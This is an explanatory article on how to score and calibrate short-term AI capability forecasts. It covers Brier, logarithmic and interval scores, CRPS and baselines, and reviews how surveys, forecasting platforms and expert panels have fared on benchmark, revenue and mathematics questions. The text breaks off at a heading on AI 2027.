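# How to calibrate short-term forecasts of AI capability: present measurements, trends and claims

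## What makes a forecast of AI capability well calibrated?

A forecast of AI capability states what AI systems will be able to do by some future date. Anyone can check a short-horizon forecast within a few months to about three years. Examples include whether a system will reach a certain test score by next summer, or how long a piece of work it will finish unaided. Longer-range forecasts, such as the year in which machines will do most human work, leave much less to check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed that field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and found that it lacks resolved forecasts for testing calibration. Short-horizon forecasts do resolve, so a forecaster can build up a record that other people can score. Most of the tools for scoring forecasts come from weather forecasting.

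### A benchmark score and three ways to forecast it

Many forecasts about AI concern a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare AI systems. In SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, each task pairs a real problem report from an open-source software project with the fix that human programmers eventually made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a system receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must then change the code. Testers run two groups of automatic tests that the system never sees. One group fails on the old code and passes once the fault is gone, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

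That share also depends on the tester's choices. *SWE-bench Verified*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, lists the wording of the instructions, the tools the model uses to read and edit files, and a cap on how much text it may process. Epoch blocks internet access so that a model cannot look up the human fix, and uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that run reliably on its machines. After Epoch upgraded this set-up in February 2026, the key models it retested did significantly better, although the models had not changed.

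OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified that month, after finding faulty tests and signs that models had been trained on the answers, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. A forecaster who wants to predict the best SWE-bench Pro score in May 2027 can start from a current measurement. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* lists a score of 93.0%, averaged over five runs, which Anthropic, another leading AI company, reported for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

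She can also fit a trend to past measurements. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 52% a year earlier (AI Stats, *SWE-Bench Pro*), and Claude Fable 5 reached 80.3% in June 2026 (The Decoder, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*). A straight line from the first score to the latest climbs about 3.6 points a month and passes 100% in January 2027, which is impossible, so she needs a curve that flattens near the top. One way to get it is to fit the trend to the odds, the number of solved tasks divided by the number of unsolved ones. The odds rose from about 1.1 to about 13 in just under a year, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, they would reach about 49 in six more months, which is a score of 98%.

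The trend also depends on which results are compared. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports the benchmark's first results, in which the best model solved only 23.3% of the tasks, but Scale ran every model in one set-up of its own. Anyone who draws a trend line from that figure to Anthropic's 93% counts a change in test conditions as progress.

The remaining starting point is a claimed trajectory, a statement by a company, an author or a critic about how fast AI will improve. A chief executive might tell an interviewer that AI will have mastered this kind of coding by the spring. He may have seen an unreleased model, or he may be speaking for investors' benefit, and the listener usually cannot tell which. Such a claim can contain information that no public measurement does, but it has no record of past errors unless somebody has kept one.

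### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Calibration is the first test of a forecaster's probabilities, whichever starting point she uses. Her probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often events occur, so that about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared stated probabilities with outcomes for 85 forecasts of rain. Rain came more often when the stated probability was higher, which shows that the forecasters knew something about the weather. But they were overconfident, because it rained only half the time when they put the probability at 80% or above.

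A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated and of no use. Suppose she answers a hundred questions about whether some AI system will pass a given threshold by a given date, and thirty turn out "yes". If she answered 30% every time, she is calibrated, but she has only stated the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes", and given no information about which thresholds would be passed. Her forecasts lack sharpness, which is how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; a standard journal article since 2007) uses this term and recommends aiming for as much sharpness as calibration allows.

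Brier's score takes account of both. For each yes-or-no question, take the stated probability p and the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the gap, and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25. Brier's original version added up the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so its scores ran from 0 to 2, and readers have to check the scale before comparing two published figures. Epoch AI uses another scale to display results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI systems as forecasters. On that scale, 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess.

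Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The unsquared gap lacks this property, because someone who believes 70% expects an average gap of 0.42 if she states 70% and only 0.30 if she states 100%.

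Gneiting and Raftery showed how strongly an improper scoring rule can reward overconfidence, using 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts were already too confident, with errors about 1.5 times as large as their spread implied. For each scoring rule, they looked for the factor by which to multiply the spread to get the best score. The factor was between 1.6 and 2.4 under four proper rules, but 0.05 and 0.02 under two improper ones. To score well under those two, a forecaster would have had to pretend to be almost certain.

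### Splitting the Brier score

If a forecaster gives an 80% probability to each of ten predictions about AI and six come true, her Brier score is (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28. If she had said 60% each time, it would have been (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. The difference of 0.04 comes from her overconfidence, and it equals the squared difference between her stated probability and the fraction that came true, (0.8 − 0.6)².

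The meteorologist Allan Murphy put this into general form in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let n be the number of forecasts in a group, P the probability they share, f the fraction of them that came true, and b the base rate across all N questions. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (n/N) × (P − f)²
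- resolution = Σ (n/N) × (f − b)²
- uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite its name. Resolution is high when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the share of events that happen, and is largest when that share is half. In the example, reliability is 0.04, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and resolution is zero because she gave every question the same probability. Siegert proves in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that reliability always equals the score of the forecasts as issued minus their score after recalibration, which here is 0.28 − 0.24 = 0.04.

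Another forecaster divides the same ten questions into two groups. He gives 80% to five of them, of which four come true, and 40% to the other five, of which two come true. His reliability term is zero, his resolution is 0.04, and his Brier score is 0.20. He is as well calibrated as someone who says 60% for every question, but he is better at telling which events are more likely to happen.

Poor reliability is easier to fix than poor resolution. If readers know that events a forecaster gives an 80% chance happen only 60% of the time, they can adjust the forecasts themselves. Zhu and Ebert, two weather-forecasting researchers, point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

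Ten forecasts are too few to show how a forecaster's stated probabilities translate into actual frequencies. If a forecaster's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time in the long run, six or fewer out of ten will still come true about one time in eight, even if the outcomes are independent. The outcomes of AI questions are often not independent, since one strong new model can settle several questions at once.

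### The logarithmic score and the superforecasters

The main alternative to Brier's rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, the ten forecasts at 80% average 0.78, and they would have averaged 0.67 at 60%.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 99% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 she would have got for saying 90%. Her logarithmic penalty is 4.6, twice the 2.3 she would have got at 90%. At 100% it is infinite, and no later successes can make up for it. This severity is useful when the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, but it also lets one careless forecast outweigh many good ones.

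Logarithmic scores can also be used to measure how strongly the outcomes favor one forecaster over another. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of a Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is the probability one forecaster gave to the whole run of outcomes divided by the probability the other gave. Saying 60% ten times made the actual outcomes about 2.8 times as probable as saying 80% did. This is rather weak evidence that the 80% forecasts were overconfident, which is consistent with the one-in-eight chance above.

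From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored forecasting tournaments that judged teams by their Brier scores. University teams assigned probabilities to political and economic events, and the Good Judgment Project, the team of the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) draws on more than a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on over 500 questions. At the end of each year, the project grouped its top 2% of forecasters, called "superforecasters", into elite teams. The superforecasters' mean Brier score was 0.093, about half the 0.189 of untrained individuals working alone.

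These people did not slip back towards the average in either of the two years that *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* covers, though most of them should have if luck had put them at the top. Elite teams and motivation probably helped, so the result does not show the effect of talent alone. Across the project's volunteers, frequently updating forecasts was the behaviour that best predicted accuracy.

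When researchers rounded the same forecasts to seven equal steps, the superforecasters' mean Brier score got 10.4% worse, while untrained individuals' scores hardly changed. So for the best forecasters, the difference between 72% and 80% was informative. The questions were about leaders, negotiations and economies, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI.

### Forecasts of a number

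Many questions about AI have numerical answers, which the forecaster can predict with an interval and a probability. For example, she might give an 80% chance that the best SWE-bench Pro score in May 2027 will lie between 94% and 99%. Over a long series of forecasts, her 80% intervals should contain the outcome 80% of the time. They are too narrow if they contain it only half the time, and too wide if they always contain it.

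Coverage by itself is as easy to fake as calibration. A forecaster can get 80% coverage on ten questions by answering "between 0 and 100%" on eight and giving absurdly narrow intervals on the other two. Gneiting and Raftery therefore recommend an interval score, which adds a penalty for missing to the width of the interval, so lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. If the best benchmark score stays at 93%, an interval from 94% to 99% scores 5 + 10 = 15, while a more cautious one from 90% to 100% scores only its width of 10.

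Forecast intervals can be narrow and have the right coverage but still be poor. In a simulation, Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods of producing 95% intervals, all with coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The method with the narrowest intervals on average scored worse than the textbook method (an interval score of 10.64 against 9.55, where lower is better) because its intervals shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

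A forecaster who states a whole probability distribution needs the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to a paper by Matheson and Winkler from 1976. Imagine a separate yes-or-no question for every possible threshold: will the result be at most 90%, at most 91%, and so on? The distribution implies a probability for each of these questions, each probability has a Brier score, and the CRPS adds them all up:

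CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

Here F(y) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most y, x is the actual result, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster puts a third of her probability on each of 94%, 96% and 98%, and the result is 97%. The squared gap is (1/3)² from 94 to 96, (2/3)² from 96 to 97, and (1/3)² from 97 to 98, so the total area is 0.78.

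The CRPS is measured in percentage points, the same unit as the quantity being forecast. For a forecast that is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so single-number forecasts and full distributions can be compared on one scale. Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS also gives credit for probability placed close to the result.

### Two baselines

A good score may only mean easy questions. Anyone can earn a Brier score near zero by predicting that no model will double its benchmark results by next Tuesday. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases. The usual remedy is to measure skill, the improvement over a simple rule that anybody could have applied to the same questions. For scores where zero is perfect:

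skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse. Against somebody who knew only the base rate, the forecaster with the ten 80% answers has a skill of 1 − 0.28/0.24, or about −0.17. (Strictly speaking, a ratio of this kind is no longer proper. For the Brier score the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.)

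Weather forecasters usually use the long-run average as their baseline. Siegert considers this a poor choice when a series has a trend or tends to stay near its last value. In his example, forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009 beat the long-run average by more than a third on the CRPS, but beat a simple rule based on the previous summer by less than a quarter.

AI scores change so quickly that almost any forecast would look good against an average of past results. Two better baselines are "no change", which takes today's best score as the forecast, and "the trend continues", which extends the curve that fits past scores. Which is harder to beat varies from case to case. On SWE-bench Pro, a no-change forecast based on the November 2025 score of 52% would have missed the result a year later by 41 points. On the older SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 74.9% to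 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI, so a no-change forecast would have missed by only six points. For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster must first turn the baseline into a probability, for instance by looking at how far the same rule has missed in the past.

For May 2027, the no-change baseline is 93% and the trend baseline is 98%. If the result is 97%, no change misses by four points and the trend by one. The forecaster who spread her probability over 94%, 96% and 98% has a CRPS of 0.78, which gives her a skill of 81% against no change but only 22% against the trend. She could have made most of her improvement over no change by extending the trend.

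## How accurate have groups of forecasters been?

Since 2016, researchers have collected tens of thousands of dated forecasts about AI, and enough of those dates have passed to show how well different groups forecast. Organisers have seldom compared their forecasters' scores with those of two simple baselines, one that assumes no change and one that assumes the trend continues. Without such a comparison, a published score often doesn't show whether the forecasters had any skill.

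### Machine-learning researchers in 2016

In 2016 the AI Impacts project asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing good Python code. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get it done in less than a year if it chose to. In February 2023 an analyst at the research organisation Rethink Priorities reviewed the median answers and judged that AI had publicly reached ten of the 32 milestones, whereas the researchers had expected about nine.

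The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). The analyst then tested whether a more cautious or a bolder panel would have done better. Multiplying every predicted time by 1.5 raised the score to 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 raised it to 0.29, so the researchers had the overall pace about right.

The researchers did less well at predicting which milestones would come first. Ten of the 32 milestones (31%) were achieved, and giving every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that base rate in 2016. Part of the weakness comes from the scoring. The analyst used a cut-off of five and a half years and rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one the researchers had stated, so a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after six counted as only 10% likely. This left 24 tasks at 10%, of which six were achieved.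 Text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine essay, calls the accuracy of the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey "mind-boggling", but doubts it because of a repeat of the survey in 2022. As a comment under the Rethink Priorities analysis explains, the new respondents still put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months and at least one that AI had clearly reached before the survey went out. Unless the second group of experts was much worse than the first, luck probably contributed to the good result in 2016.

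### Metaculus

Thousands of volunteers give probabilities on public questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which combines them into a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In 2023 Metaculus reviewed all its resolved questions about AI, 64 with a yes-or-no answer and 88 with a numerical one. On the yes-or-no questions, the community's median had a Brier score of 0.207. A second version, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result further from 50%, scored 0.182. The two versions had a skill of 17% and 27% relative to always forecasting 50%.

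An earlier analysis had called the community's forecasts "near chance". Metaculus replied with a simulation in which a perfectly calibrated median still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So 64 questions are too few to either reject or establish good calibration.

The community did better on numerical questions. Its average CRPS, with each question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the range. That is a skill of 44%, but most people who knew last year's value could have beaten the even spread. According to one of the analysts, the community was also overconfident on the numerical questions it got most wrong.

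Metaculus did not report whether its forecasters had expected too much or too little progress. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation that had commissioned 111 AI questions on the site in 2019, checked this for the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. It found no overall bias, because errors on different subjects had cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new papers in various AI fields. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, but the error was small enough to be due to chance.

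Open Philanthropy's analyst saw problems with reading these results as AI doing surprisingly well on tests while the rest of the world fails to keep up. One computing question, for instance, concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers posted in half a year may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also closed before, or very soon after, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

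When the forecasters overestimated a value, they tended to miss by a wide margin, with the true value falling below the 10th percentile of their distribution more often than between the 10th and the 50th. They were no less accurate when forecasting about two years ahead than when forecasting less than a year ahead.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

The best-known early miss involved two language-model benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created MATH, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per question.

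*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of their forecast distributions. Their forecast for recognising actions in videos was also somewhat too low. The only forecast that was slightly too high was for a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures.

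The forecasters had some bad luck, because the paper with the 50.3% result appeared on the day the question resolved. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, and its members did not have that limit. They gave about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50.3% by 2026, four years after the paper appeared. Steinhardt had thought Hypermind's forecasts too bold, and he suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters.

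In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score that month was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he judges that the Metaculus community did about as well as he had. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH right this time but missed MMLU badly again. A year earlier, their median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5%, even though Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing models' advances would already give 74.2%.

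So people who followed the field closely corrected their expectations within weeks of the 2022 surprise, while a crowd of generalists corrected only some of theirs. This evidence is thin because it comes from only two questions. Some people also had information that wasn't public. One participant in the Hypermind contest did not forecast on the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before its release.

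### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of these had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had put on four AI outcomes that occurred:

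| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off in every row. The four outcomes are far from independent, because improvements in the same kind of language model lay behind all of them. If they were independent, the Bayes factor in favour of the experts would be about 65, which would be strong evidence.

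The experts may also have done better because they had read the news, rather than because they had better judgement. The 50.3% result on MATH appeared just as the tournament was starting. Steinhardt found that in the first round the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, as if they had not heard of the 50.3% result. They raised their forecasts in the final round, but not enough.

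Across all the tournament's resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. Participants were also too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. A general habit of doubting new technology therefore cannot explain the low forecasts for AI.

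The organisers also compared the participants with simple rules, and individual superforecasters and experts beat neither a no-change forecast nor an extrapolation of the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat the trend extrapolation.

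These comparisons cover all 38 questions, only a few of which were about AI. Many of the others were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do very well on such questions. But a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong for MATH. The tournament is therefore good evidence for taking the median of many forecasts, but weak evidence that a trend line beats people at forecasting AI.

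### The AI Digest survey for 2025

After two years of rapid AI progress, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers what the best AI systems would score at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, in the middle of that period.

Epoch AI scored the answers. The table shows the results for the five benchmarks. Where the best score changed after o3, the new score is in brackets. The last column uses the skill formula, with absolute error, to compare the median forecast with a forecast of no change from the latest score available at the time.

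| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human experts' reference score) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 23% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
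| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, where some respondents had not extrapolated the trend and others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores for hacking. It was seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents reasoned that companies compete hard on that benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly to the ceiling once they start to climb.

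The group's forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because errors cancelled out. The median of people who answered before o3 was about 30% below the outcome, and the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. The starting score of 24% is also only roughly comparable with the outcome, because it came from OpenAI's internal tests and the outcome came from Epoch AI's. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 scored at most 18.7%.

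The remaining questions concerned risk, revenue and public opinion. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and respondents estimated the chance that it would raise each rating during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability of models to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both ratings from "low" to "medium". The median was only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but OpenAI raised that rating too, from "medium" to "high". Many respondents had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help in creating such a threat. OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, from its system during the year, so that question has no answer. The median forecasts for the other three have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time would have scored, but three questions are too few to judge accuracy.

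Respondents underestimated revenue most of all. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap arose because the survey form gave an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

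But the forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual share was about 0.6%.

Nearly three quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less, and half of the group expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Their median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks and on revenue, although a group with these views might be expected to forecast too high. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected them later, so people's views of the 2030s were little guide to how well they would forecast the next twelve months.

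AI Digest has repeated the exercise for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift (how much faster people work with AI than without it) and public opinion. Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave 25 January as the closing date. AI Digest has no final results to score because 2026 is not yet over.

### Were the intervals wide enough?

About a third of the respondents to the 2025 survey also gave 80% intervals. Epoch AI found that the share of these intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%. The share was 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue.

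The 81% average is weaker evidence of good calibration than it appears, because all the respondents answered the same five questions. If one more benchmark had jumped as Cybench did, everyone's results would have been worse. The revenue question shows how quickly that can happen. Respondents who entered intervals may also be more careful than those who didn't.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, took a less favourable view of the forecasts made by readers of his website. In November 2024, he invited readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) to answer 30 questions about the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. The questions included whether people would be able to buy a robot that does laundry and how much the leading AI companies would be worth. When the answer was a number, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain it.

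Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, studied how his readers' forecasts were distributed because it was too early to grade them. He concluded that the readers were probably overconfident. Overconfidence can show up before a question resolves. If one person is 90% sure that a number will lie between 10 and 20, and another is 90% sure that it will lie between 40 and 60, at least one of them will be wrong. When many people's 90% ranges don't overlap, more than a tenth of the ranges must miss, whatever the answer is.

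This argument shows that the group as a whole is overconfident. It doesn't show which members are, or whether they expect too much or too little of AI. The 2027 questions will be the first direct test of his conclusion.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. Its 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists answer a new set of questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

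The panel's medians leave out a great deal of uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to the uncertainty each expert expressed. As groups, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they usually expected less progress.

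Most of the questions concern 2030 or 2040, but in spring 2026 the panel also forecast the record 80% time horizon for AI systems at the end of that year. A system with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The evaluation group METR estimates time horizons by testing systems on software tasks of known length. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of December was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

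On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. This result accounted for more than four fifths of the rise the experts had expected by the end of the year. A record cannot fall, so the public's median was already too low. For the experts' median to be right, the record would have to rise by only another tenth in the more than seven months left.

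The superforecasters seem to have changed their minds since 2022. The institute asked when a system would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours, and their median answer was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual effect on society more than the experts had.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

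Forecasters with low estimates pointed out that people had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, and many thought the others would need new concepts that current AI could not produce. Those with high estimates cited AI's recent gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems.

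On 20 November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked it out with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, in September, and that Alpöge and a colleague announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

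The panel had put most of its probability on a much later date, but its 10% for 2027 will probably still get an excellent score. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says it is, and the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he lowered his forecast for 2027 to 2% after reading those rules. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because he took the statement from Google DeepMind seriously.

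The 2030 forecast is therefore the better test, but it has not yet resolved. Clay's president has said that the prize rules predate AI, and International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize. If the question resolves "yes", the panel's 20% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.64 and Mayland's 40% forecast 0.36.

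Like the panel, other forecasters were cautious. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people forecast when an AI system "operating independently" would solve a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median in June 2026 was December 2035. The Riemann proof may not meet the stricter condition of independence, since Alpöge guided the work.

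### Which way the errors run

Forecasters have usually underestimated benchmark scores. The few exceptions are the test on altered images in 2022 and SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Forecasters have more often overestimated things outside the models, such as the number of research papers, the growth of supercomputers and the public's interest in AI. But revenue grew much faster in 2025 than a group of AI enthusiasts expected, so a forecaster cannot simply raise every benchmark estimate and lower every other estimate.

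One-year forecasts of benchmark scores seem to have improved since 2022. Errors are given here as ratios of odds, so that they can be compared at different score levels. On MATH in June 2022, the actual odds of a problem being solved were about seven times what the Hypermind forecasters had predicted, and on MMLU they were 1.6 times the forecast. In the AI Digest survey, the largest error was on Cybench, where the actual odds were 2.8 times the forecast. They were 1.8 times the forecast on OSWorld and almost equal to it on FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was too high, at 1.7 times the actual odds.

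Some of this improvement may come from differences between the forecasters. Hypermind's were professional generalists, while AI Digest's respondents followed the field and expected fast progress. A group like that might have done better in 2021 as well. The benchmarks also differed, and good results on five benchmarks in a single year could be luck.

Forecasts still miss by the most when capability jumps suddenly. A single paper raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%, o3 raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, and one new model doubled the 80% time horizon. In each case the median forecast was for slower progress. The error on the hardest mathematics has become less extreme, however. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold medal that came three years later. In 2025 the panel gave a 20% chance to a solution to a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, which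 is a far harder achievement, even allowing for the Clay Institute's two-year wait.

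## How have named forecasters, scenarios and company announcements held up?

The panels and crowds covered earlier answered questions that an organiser wrote. People who forecast AI in interviews, blog posts and prospectuses choose their own wording and deadlines, and often judge for themselves whether they were right. Checking their forecasts requires the exact words and the date, and the same standard for people who expected a lot from AI and people who expected little.

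### AI 2027

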